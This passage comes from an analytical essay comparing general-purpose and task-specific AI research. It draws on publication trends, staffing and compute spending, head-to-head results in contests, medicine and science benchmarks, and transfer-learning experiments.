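Balance and the Rao-Stirling measure rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly rose earlier and more smoothly. The broad pattern was similar when Klinger and colleagues chose the AI papers differently, used another program to identify topics, or took 1,000 papers from each year so that recent ones didn't dominate. In some of these variants diversity also declined towards the end, but stagnation is the safer description.

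Diversity stopped rising three years before GPT-3, and the data end a few months after it, so the change is hard to attribute to general-purpose models. Khanbayov and Kurban's more recent data suggest that the trend depends on the conference. At ACL, the five largest topics have taken a growing share of papers. At NeurIPS, older subjects such as optimisation still account for many papers, though their share has fallen.

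Klinger and colleagues also found that company research was narrower. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company-affiliated author were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, recommendation systems and deep learning hardware, and less on health, ethics and law.

The evidence is weaker in a comparison of 188 individual organisations that adjusts for how many papers each one published. Of 18 estimates of the effect of being a company, 15 are negative, but only five of those are more than twice their standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft. Being close to the centre of the field may matter more than being a company.

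Even a perfect measure of topic diversity would not quite measure the balance between general-purpose and task-specific research. If researchers apply the same language model to law, medicine and chemistry, topic diversity goes up even though the field has become more dependent on one general-purpose system.

### What papers leave out

Companies that train the largest models publish only part of what they learn. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished and that information on the training compute of models since 2024 is scarce. Google ranked first or second by number of language-model papers every year from 2019 to 2023, according to Xia and colleagues, but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University were among the leaders. The companies'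 staff and computing budgets grew rapidly over the same years, so the change in the rankings doesn't mean that they were doing less research.

AI writing tools probably have the opposite effect and inflate the counts, because they make papers quicker to produce. Shares are more reliable than totals if researchers in every topic adopt these tools at about the same rate. But people who study language models probably adopted the tools sooner, in which case the shares also overstate the shift.

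An older approach counts projects by their stated aim instead of counting papers. A 2017 survey by Seth Baum found 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, and a 2020 update by Baum and colleagues found 72. Such a count captures intentions that a keyword search would miss. But it gives a handful of enthusiasts the same weight as DeepMind, and some of the increase could come from more thorough searching.

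### Staff numbers

Headcount doesn't depend on what a company chooses to publish. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assembles data on research labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Economists use these data to estimate the returns to research effort. The paper's headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a similar rate from 2022 to 2024.

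Estimates of staff growth at individual companies differ by source. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts annual staff growth at 2 times for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for DeepMind. Using Epoch AI's staff counts, the post puts it at 1.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. Epoch AI relies on company statements and press reports, while market research firms often give higher numbers and don't publish their methods. Over three years, Anthropic's staff would grow 14-fold at the lower rate and 27-fold at the higher one.

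Comparisons between companies are rough too. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, the database behind many of these figures, counts all full-time staff at OpenAI, including support roles, but only the main AI division at Google, whose support staff may work elsewhere in the company. Job advertisements might help to separate researchers from other staff, but Epoch AI found that recent growth in openings was concentrated in technical roles that help customers use AI. Advertisements also show only the jobs a company wants to fill, so 20 openings could be for a large existing team or a new one.

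Since 2025, AI systems have also done a growing part of the work. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code is a poor measure of research, and the real gain is surely much smaller. Technical workers in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported a productivity gain from AI of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a gain of that size would mean headcount now considerably understates effort.

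The most serious problem in measuring the shift is the selection of companies in the data. Epoch AI chose companies that have general-purpose models near the frontier or are among the most commercially important developers. No matching series covers the people who build systems for reading X-rays, forecasting demand or inspecting factory parts. These records can show that effort on general-purpose models grew very fast, but not whether it grew at the expense of task-specific research.

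### Computing budgets

Much of the cost of AI research is compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, based on the company's projections from late that year.

Most research compute doesn't go into the models that companies release. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, using press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". If that means two years, the company spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and $5 billion on research and training together. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs. The largest was for GPT-4.5, with an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per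 chip-hour would cost about $350 million.

The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data production, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. If the accounts spread the research cost over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the two-year guess.

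OpenAI could have been unusual. When two smaller Chinese companies went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation:

| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
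| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain because about 40% of the company's training cost is a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%.

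The training compute of released models, the number people track most closely, excludes most of the compute that goes into finding better methods. The larger figure that includes this compute has no breakdown by subject. A company's accounts would look the same whether it spent its experimental budget on a network design that helps with everything or on getting better at spreadsheets.

Research compute now has a third use, which is running AI agents that write code for researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an estimate that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month, which would be 64-fold growth in six months. The two figures roughly agree, although the first is a share of compute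 and the second is usage valued at public prices. To combine staff, experiments and agents into one measure of effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. They found almost no data on how much companies spend on agents for research.

Databases of trained models at least record which field a model is for. Epoch AI, for example, keeps a separate database of models trained on biological data, with estimates of their training compute. These records could show how much compute goes into models for different domains, but counting models would be a misleading way to measure research effort. If one general-purpose model replaces 20 specialised ones, the count drops from 20 to 1, even if more people are working on those 20 tasks than before.

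### A rule that separates system and goal

Several of the errors in paper counts come from using one label for both the system that a paper studies and the purpose of the research. Someone reading a sample of papers could ask about each separately:

1. Can the trained model in the paper do many different tasks without being trained again from scratch? If so, the system is general, and otherwise it is specific.
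2. Is the paper's main claim about many tasks, and does the paper test it on at least two different ones? If so, the goal is general, and otherwise it is specific.

The reader should use only the paper itself and ignore its later influence.

AutoSurvey, which Xue and colleagues mention among tools for researchers, uses language models to find papers, sort them and write a literature review. The system is general, but the goal is a single task. Mamba is a network design from 2023 that competes with the Transformer. It carries forward a compact summary of earlier input instead of comparing every position with every other, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of a text rather than the square of the length. Its developers trained language models with it and also tested it on audio and DNA, so both the system and the goal are general. NeRF, short for neural radiance fields, trains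 a network on photographs of one scene to draw that scene from new angles, so both the system and the goal are specific.

| Paper | System | Goal | "Language model" in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | General | Specific | Yes |
| Mamba | General | General | No |
| NeRF | Specific | Specific | No |

A search of titles would count AutoSurvey as general-purpose research and miss Mamba, which has a much better claim to the description.

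The rule doesn't settle every case. Each model in "Attention Is All You Need" could do only one task, so the system is specific. The paper covers both translation and parsing, but whether that makes its goal general depends on whether the reader thinks its main claim is about the design or about translation. Two people should therefore code each paper, so that their rate of disagreement can be measured.

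This would take fairly little work, because a random sample of 400 papers from each year would be enough to estimate any share to within about 5 percentage points, apart from coding mistakes. It could also change the measured shares considerably. If 40% of the 3,720 papers with a language-model keyword in 2025 had a specific goal, then language-model research with a general goal would make up 11% of that year's papers instead of 19%.

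## Direct comparisons of general and specialised systems

Researchers can compare the results of general and specialised AI research by giving the same test to a general-purpose model and a system built for the task being tested. Papers, staff numbers and budgets only measure the effort that goes into the research. The general-purpose model has done better in most recent comparisons, but it was often newer and usually used more computing power.

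### Contests in mathematics and programming

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which software can check every step of a proof. The systems then took two to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, worked directly from the official problem texts. It solved five problems within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental general-purpose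 model from OpenAI also scored 35 that year.

The seven-point difference is equivalent to one problem, and the problems were different each year, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Gemini was better at mathematics. Gemini's ability to work without expert translators is a clearer improvement. The shorter time is hard to interpret, because a company can finish sooner by using more chips at once, and this version of Gemini explored several possible solutions in parallel.

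Gemini's preparation wasn't purely general either. Google trained this version further on data for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. All of this is task-specific research effort, and nobody outside Google knows what Gemini would have scored without it. The IMO's coordinators graded Gemini's answers but did not examine the system.

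By 2026 the contest was no longer hard enough to distinguish the best systems from one another. In July AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced scores of 100% on that year's problems.

Two OpenAI systems allow a closer comparison, because they came from the same company and attempted the same problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describes how its researchers turned o1, a general-purpose model that reasons step by step before it answers, into a specialised entrant for the 2024 contest, o1-ioi:

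1. They continued o1's reinforcement learning, now on difficult programming problems.
2. They split each contest problem into its separately scored parts and had the model write 10,000 candidate programs for each part.
3. They ran the candidates on 256 test inputs, which the model had also generated, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
4. They ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, with weights tuned on earlier years' contests.
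5. They submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the most that the rules allow.

They later tested o3, a newer reasoning model, without this strategy. They also simulated contests from CodeForces, a competition website that rates programmers in much the same way as chess players:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | 93 |
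| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. More than half of that came from a very simple step, which was to discard programs that failed the example tests supplied with the problem. o3 then added another 510 points. In the standard formula for such ratings, the chance that competitor A beats competitor B is

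$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 510 points means winning about 95% of the time.

At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. After the contest, OpenAI's researchers tried o3 on the same problems. They had it write about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. o3 scored 396, above the gold threshold of roughly 360.

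o1-ioi would also have reached gold, with 362 points, if it could have submitted 10,000 programs per problem instead of 50. It had often written a good program that the strategy then failed to pick. So much of o3's advantage may have been in recognising which of its programs were correct. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two. People had designed a similar check into o1-ioi, while o3 developed it through reinforcement learning.

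That fits Sutton's argument that methods which use more computation overtake those which rely on built-in human knowledge. But OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of that compute from that of dropping the hand-built strategy. It also doesn't give the share of o3's extra training that was on programming. If most of it was, o3 had more programming training than its specialised predecessor, despite being a general-purpose model.

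### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 general-purpose models went beyond contest problems, whose setters already know the solutions, and began to solve famous open problems. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written proof checker found no errors.

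The proof involved extensive expert direction. Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics and had been preoccupied with the problem since childhood. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing an approach that combined two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem.

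The argument is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a length of $\sqrt{X}$, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of length 1,000. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

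An earlier attempt gives some idea of what the direction contributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had simply asked Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude had found a new result on a related question but no proof. The comparison is rough because mathematicians and AI companies published many new results that autumn, and Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October.

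How much computing the proof took is also unclear. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed his prompts or compute budget. It also reports that in September OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on a set of mathematics problems, and a week later announced a solution to another famous one, the Navier–Stokes problem. The length of the Riemann proof is a poor guide to the effort behind it, because five days after its release Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines.

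The case is strong evidence that general-purpose models can do highly specialised work, but much weaker evidence about whether general-purpose research is more productive, because nobody gave a specialised theorem prover the same expert, six weeks and computing budget. Alpöge and Claude also depended on Lean, which is itself a specialised tool. Claude's attempt to write the argument in prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable.

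### Medical questions and images

Benchmarks allow more systematic comparisons than famous problems, and medicine has some of the best-known ones. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general-purpose models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in *Nature Medicine*, in June 2026. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, which scores agreement with expert clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results:

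| System | Type | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude leads OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gaps on HealthBench are much larger, at 14 points or more.

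These benchmarks may favour the general-purpose models. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers of the paper by Oermann and colleagues worried that such models had seen the answers during training, so the team added 100 questions based on physicians' real queries to language models. Twelve clinicians, three per answer, judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models again did better, and the clinical tools performed about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

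The 100 queries are the best evidence in the study, because exam answers memorised in training would have helped much less, but they aren't conclusive. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that general-purpose models are more fluent and conversational, which gives them an advantage when clinicians rank answers as a whole. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and the study could not be reproduced. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, which Oermann denied. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general-purpose models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. Nobody has shown that either kind of system improves patients' health.

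Even if the ranking is right, it may not compare general with specialised research. The makers of the two clinical tools don't publish which models the tools are built on. If a tool adds a search of the medical literature to a general-purpose model, the study measured the effect of that addition, and perhaps of an older underlying model.

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, avoided much of this problem. They tested 18 models that take both images and text on 12 sets of medical data, which included X-rays, tissue samples and photographs of skin. Within each family of models they paired a general-purpose model with a medical one of the same design and similar size. For example, they compared Google's Gemma with MedGemma, its medical version. To estimate the average difference between the two types, they fitted a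 model of the form

$$y = \alpha + \beta g + u_{\text{dataset}} + u_{\text{family}} + u_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's score on one dataset, and $g$ is 1 for a general-purpose model and 0 for a medical one. The $u$ terms allow for some datasets being harder than others and for some model families and individual models being better overall, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Then $\beta$ is the average gap between general-purpose and medical models.

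As released, the medical models had some advantage over the general-purpose ones, mostly on image types from their medical training, but it was inconsistent across datasets and model families. Zhong and colleagues then lightly adapted the general-purpose models. For diagnosis, they trained only a simple classifier on the unchanged network's output. For answering questions about images, they trained a small number of added weights and the part that connects the image network to the language network. The adapted models often matched or beat the best unadapted medical models.

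That comparison is more useful to a hospital than to a researcher, because the general-purpose model had received examples of the task and the medical model hadn't. Zhong and colleagues, however, adapted both kinds of model to unfamiliar types of image, and the general-purpose models still often did as well or better. Many of the medical models are general-purpose models with further medical training, so they had more training compute than the models they were built from. Usually the general-purpose model has more, which makes it notable that the extra training didn't help more.

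### Scientific benchmarks

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question asks what can be concluded from experimental evidence such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The 24 general-purpose models answered 37.3% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25.0% for the four science-specialised models. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised model scored 29.0%.

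All four specialised models come from Intern, a series developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, so their average reflects the characteristics of that series as much as the effect of specialisation. The general-purpose group includes most of the leading companies' recent models, several set to reason for longer than usual. Han and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size, training and settings.

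One of the four is Intern-S1-Pro. Its developers' paper, *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presents it as a generalist that can be specialised, and uses it to argue that general models beat specialised ones. The same model therefore counts as specialised in a comparison that the general side won, and as general in another that the general side also won. Both labels are defensible, because the model handles ordinary language, code and images, but its developers also trained it on more than 100 specialised scientific tasks.

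The general model Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 over 21 tasks, compared with 39.2 for Biology-Instruction, a specialised model for analysing DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Biology-Instruction scored higher on four of the tasks, including sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 63.1 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.5.

Two tasks account for nearly half of Intern-S1-Pro's overall lead over the specialised model, Biology-Instruction. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 on predicting how strongly a protein glows, against 2.6 for Biology-Instruction, and 72.7 on classifying enzymes, against 19.8. Without these two tasks, its average lead falls from 13 points to about 8. A score of 2.6 means the specialised model learned almost nothing about the task, which might reflect a problem with its training more than a general weakness of specialised models.

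Both models learned from the same biological data, which makes this comparison better than most. But Zou and colleagues rewrote the data for Intern-S1-Pro in more fluent language, and their model is also larger, with one trillion weights. They credit the combination of its size and its stronger general reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two. Training each model on the other's version of the text would have shown how much of the gap came from the wording.

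### Where specialised training still pays

The same biology tasks also provide some of the best evidence in favour of specialisation. Zou and colleagues gave them to several leading general-purpose models:

| Model | Trained on this biology dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | Yes | 52.5 |
| Biology-Instruction | Yes | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not known | 12.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not known | 10.7 |
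| GPT-5.2 | Not known | 10.2 |

Biology-Instruction scored more than three times as high as any of the leading models with no publicly known special preparation for these tasks. DNA sequences are unlike most web text, so a model that hasn't been trained on such tasks has little relevant data to draw on. The preparation seems to matter more here than whether the model is general or specialised, although the highest score came from having both. These scores don't measure how much of general-purpose models' progress comes from task-specific data of this kind.

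GraphCast, a specialised system that Google DeepMind built to predict global weather, was more accurate than Europe's leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested in 2023. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, won its field's main contest in 2020 by a wide margin. Both results show that research on a single task can still produce very large advances when the task has plenty of data and a clear measure of error. They aren't evidence that specialised AI is better than general AI, because both systems beat earlier specialised methods, not general-purpose models.

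Systems can also be better in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess who wasn't involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Another physician, Joel Selanikio, prefers OpenEvidence's answers partly because they include references and are laid out for clinicians. A company that works on these features can make its product more useful without raising its benchmark scores.

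### Hybrid systems

Many of the most successful systems combine a general-purpose model with task-specific work. Under the rule for classifying papers described earlier, the system is general and the goal is specific. These systems don't clearly support either side of the argument, since supporters of general-purpose research can point to the model and supporters of specialised research can point to the task-specific work.

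OpenAI's February 2025 paper concluded that o3 no longer needed o1-ioi's hand-built strategy. Eight months later, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a very similar strategy in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. Their system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits programs from them in rotation. With this system, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with publicly downloadable weights to reach the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems.

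In the chip model discussed earlier, a specialised product loses its value when the next general-purpose one overtakes it. OpenAI's strategy likewise became unnecessary there within months, but it was still valuable to researchers who had only a weaker model, and they could apply it to a new model without starting again. Task-specific research can therefore keep some of its value for longer than a specialised chip, at least until it becomes unnecessary for freely available models too.

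Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO, from 2025, has a general-purpose model play several doctors, who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and monitor the cost. Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO, with o3 as the underlying model, correctly diagnosed about 80% of a set of difficult published cases. o3 on its own was nearly as accurate, but the tests it ordered cost more than three times as much. On a benchmark that recorded only accuracy, Microsoft's task-specific work would seem to have achieved very little.

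Developers can also build a specialised component into a general-purpose model. Intern-S1-Pro has a separate component for signals that change over time, such as heart recordings and animal calls. On a set of nine tasks of this kind, it scored higher than every general-purpose model that Zou and colleagues compared it with. On one task it scored 88.3 out of 100, while the next best model scored 17.9. Those models were mostly small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-5-mini, so a gap this large might not hold against the best models. Still, the researchers improved a general-purpose model by designing a component for a particular kind of data, the sort of work that Sutton expected to lose out.

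### Unmatched compute

All these comparisons measure finished systems. To learn how productive the research was, we would also need to know what resources each system took to develop. The most obvious difference is in compute.

A rough adjustment shows how much it could matter. Suppose a benchmark score rises by $b$ points whenever training compute increases tenfold. If the general-purpose model scores $S_g$ with compute $C_g$, and the specialised one scores $S_s$ with compute $C_s$, the gap that compute doesn't explain is

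$$(S_g - S_s) - b \log_{10}\frac{C_g}{C_s}$$

The gap on SEE is 12.3 points. With $b$ at 10, training compute would account for the whole gap if the general-purpose models had 17 times as much of it. With $b$ at 5, they would have needed nearly 290 times as much. Nobody has published a value of $b$ for SEE, or the training compute of most of the models. But a factor of 17 is not implausible, because the compute used for the largest models grows that much in about 21 months.

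There is also no agreed way to attribute a general-purpose model's compute to a single task. For example, a general-purpose model might be trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP and be useful for 1,000 tasks, while a system specialised for one of them is trained with $10^{22}$. The general-purpose model used 10,000 times as much compute if the whole training run counts, but only ten times as much if its compute is divided equally among the tasks. The first figure is appropriate for someone who needs just one task, while the second makes more sense for a company that sells the model for all of them.

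Covering more tasks seems to require a bigger model. Zou and colleagues cite work on machine translation in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times larger than a model for one. That is still smaller than hundreds of separate models combined, but each translation may have to pass through a much larger network. Intern-S1-Pro reduces the computation needed by using only 22 billion of its trillion weights at a time.

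The systems can also differ in how much compute they use to answer, and the general-purpose system doesn't always have the advantage. At the IOI, the specialised o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, while the general-purpose o3 wrote only about 1,000 for a whole problem. o3 may have used more compute per program, so these counts don't show which system used more in total.

Timing complicates these comparisons even when compute is equal. Developers of a newer system can use everything researchers have published since the older one, including lessons from the older system. OpenAI's researchers say they built on what they had learned from o1-ioi when they tested o3. If work on a specialised system helps a general-purpose model overtake it, comparing their results understates the contribution of the specialised research.

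The published comparisons probably aren't a fair sample either. Google had good reason to announce a gold medal, and a company whose general-purpose model lost to its own specialised system would have had less reason to publicise the result. Benchmark authors can also have a stake in the results. Han and colleagues are affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the general-purpose Qwen models, and they tested three of those models on SEE.

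### A matched comparison

The missing experiment would give general-purpose and specialised research the same resources and measure how much progress each makes. It could go as follows:

1. Choose 20 tasks and set a target score for each in advance. Include some tasks with little data, since shared research may serve these badly.
2. Recruit research teams and assign them at random to two groups. Every team gets the same starting methods, raw data, time and budget. The budget has to cover staff, experiments and data preparation, so that neither side can hide human work.
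3. Have each team in one group develop a single model for all 20 tasks. Have each team in the other group develop 20 separate systems.
4. At the end, measure the total training compute that each team's methods need to reach all the targets.

Comparing this with what the best methods available at the start would have needed gives the team's efficiency gain. Both groups should have the same baseline, so that neither benefits from a poor starting point. The results for individual tasks would also matter, because one very hard task could dominate the total. Unlike the simple spillover model, this design allows specialised teams to reuse their own findings from one task on another.

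The experiment would be expensive mainly because equally funded teams can get very different results. Suppose that efficiency gains typically vary between teams by a factor of 2, and that general-purpose research is 1.5 times as productive. By the standard formula for trial size, the experiment would need about 46 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If general-purpose research were three times as productive, about seven teams in each group would be enough, but even 14 teams would be far too expensive with leading models.

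A smaller version may now be feasible, because AI agents can do some of the research. Researchers could assign copies of the same agent to both groups, which would remove differences in skill between teams, though not differences in luck. The agents would have to work with small models, which could bias the result against general-purpose research, since a small network has less capacity to learn 20 tasks. Repeating the experiment with several model sizes would show whether general-purpose teams do relatively better as models grow.

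## Transfer experiments: whether work on one task helps another

Transfer experiments isolate the effect of sharing better than comparisons of finished systems do. Researchers train a model on one task, test it on another, and compare it with a control model that didn't have the extra training. The difference shows how much training on one task helps with another. This is related to the fraction $s_{ij}$ in the spillover model, but $s_{ij}$ describes research effort rather than training.

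### From English text to Python code

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much ordinary text helps a language model learn to predict code in Python, a programming language. They trained some models on Python alone. Others learned first from 24 billion characters of text and were then fine-tuned on Python. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When Python is scarce, it follows

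$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of weights in the model. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ is about 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

One model had 40 million weights and was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives a $D_T$ of about 142 million characters, so pre-training was worth roughly 475 times as much Python as the fine-tuning data contained. The paper's chart shows a factor of about 1,000 for the same model, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

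With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ rises by a factor of only $10^{0.18}$, or 1.5, so pre-training is worth about 72 times the fine-tuning data instead of 475. This is likely because a model can learn some of the same things from text and from Python, such as how to use a name consistently, so it needs the text less when it has plenty of Python.

With enough Python data, pre-training hurt performance. Small pre-trained models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", but they did little tuning to try to remove it and say large models might behave differently.

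Larger models gained more from pre-training. Making the model 10 times as large raised $D_T$ about as much as fine-tuning on 100 times as much Python. If this holds for other tasks, the benefit of sharing pre-training across tasks should grow with model size.

Web text contains some Python, which could have explained the result. Before fine-tuning, the larger models performed as if they had seen Python equal to 0.3% of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python. If the Python already in the web text had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, so most of the effect was probably real transfer.

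Later work suggests that transfer has a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a formula of the form

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

to a language model with 2.8 billion weights. $L$ is the model's prediction error on the target task, $p$ is the amount of pre-training data, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the error that no amount of data would remove. The exponents are new ones, fitted to these experiments. As $p$ grows, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks to nothing but the "transfer gap" $G$ remains, and only data on the target task can make up for it. A small gap means that a task benefits greatly from general pre-training. For image models, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data mattered most, then the size of the model, while the amount of fine-tuning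 data mattered relatively little.

### One model for many robots

Robotics researchers have traditionally trained a separate model for each robot, and sometimes for each room. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, combined 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot and trained shared models on data from nine robot arms. One of these models, RT-1-X, has the same network design as the earlier RT-1, which they trained on one dataset at a time as a control.

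On five small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded 50% more often on average than the single-dataset models. On large datasets it did worse than RT-1:

| Test | RT-1, one dataset (% success) | RT-1-X, nine robots (% success) | RT-2-X, nine robots (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX robot at Stanford | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| WidowX robot at Berkeley | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google's robot | 92 | 73 | 91 |

O'Neill and colleagues think RT-1-X was too small to learn from so much varied data. RT-2-X did better, but it has about 1,500 times as many weights and also learned from images and text on the web, so RT-1 isn't a fair control for it.

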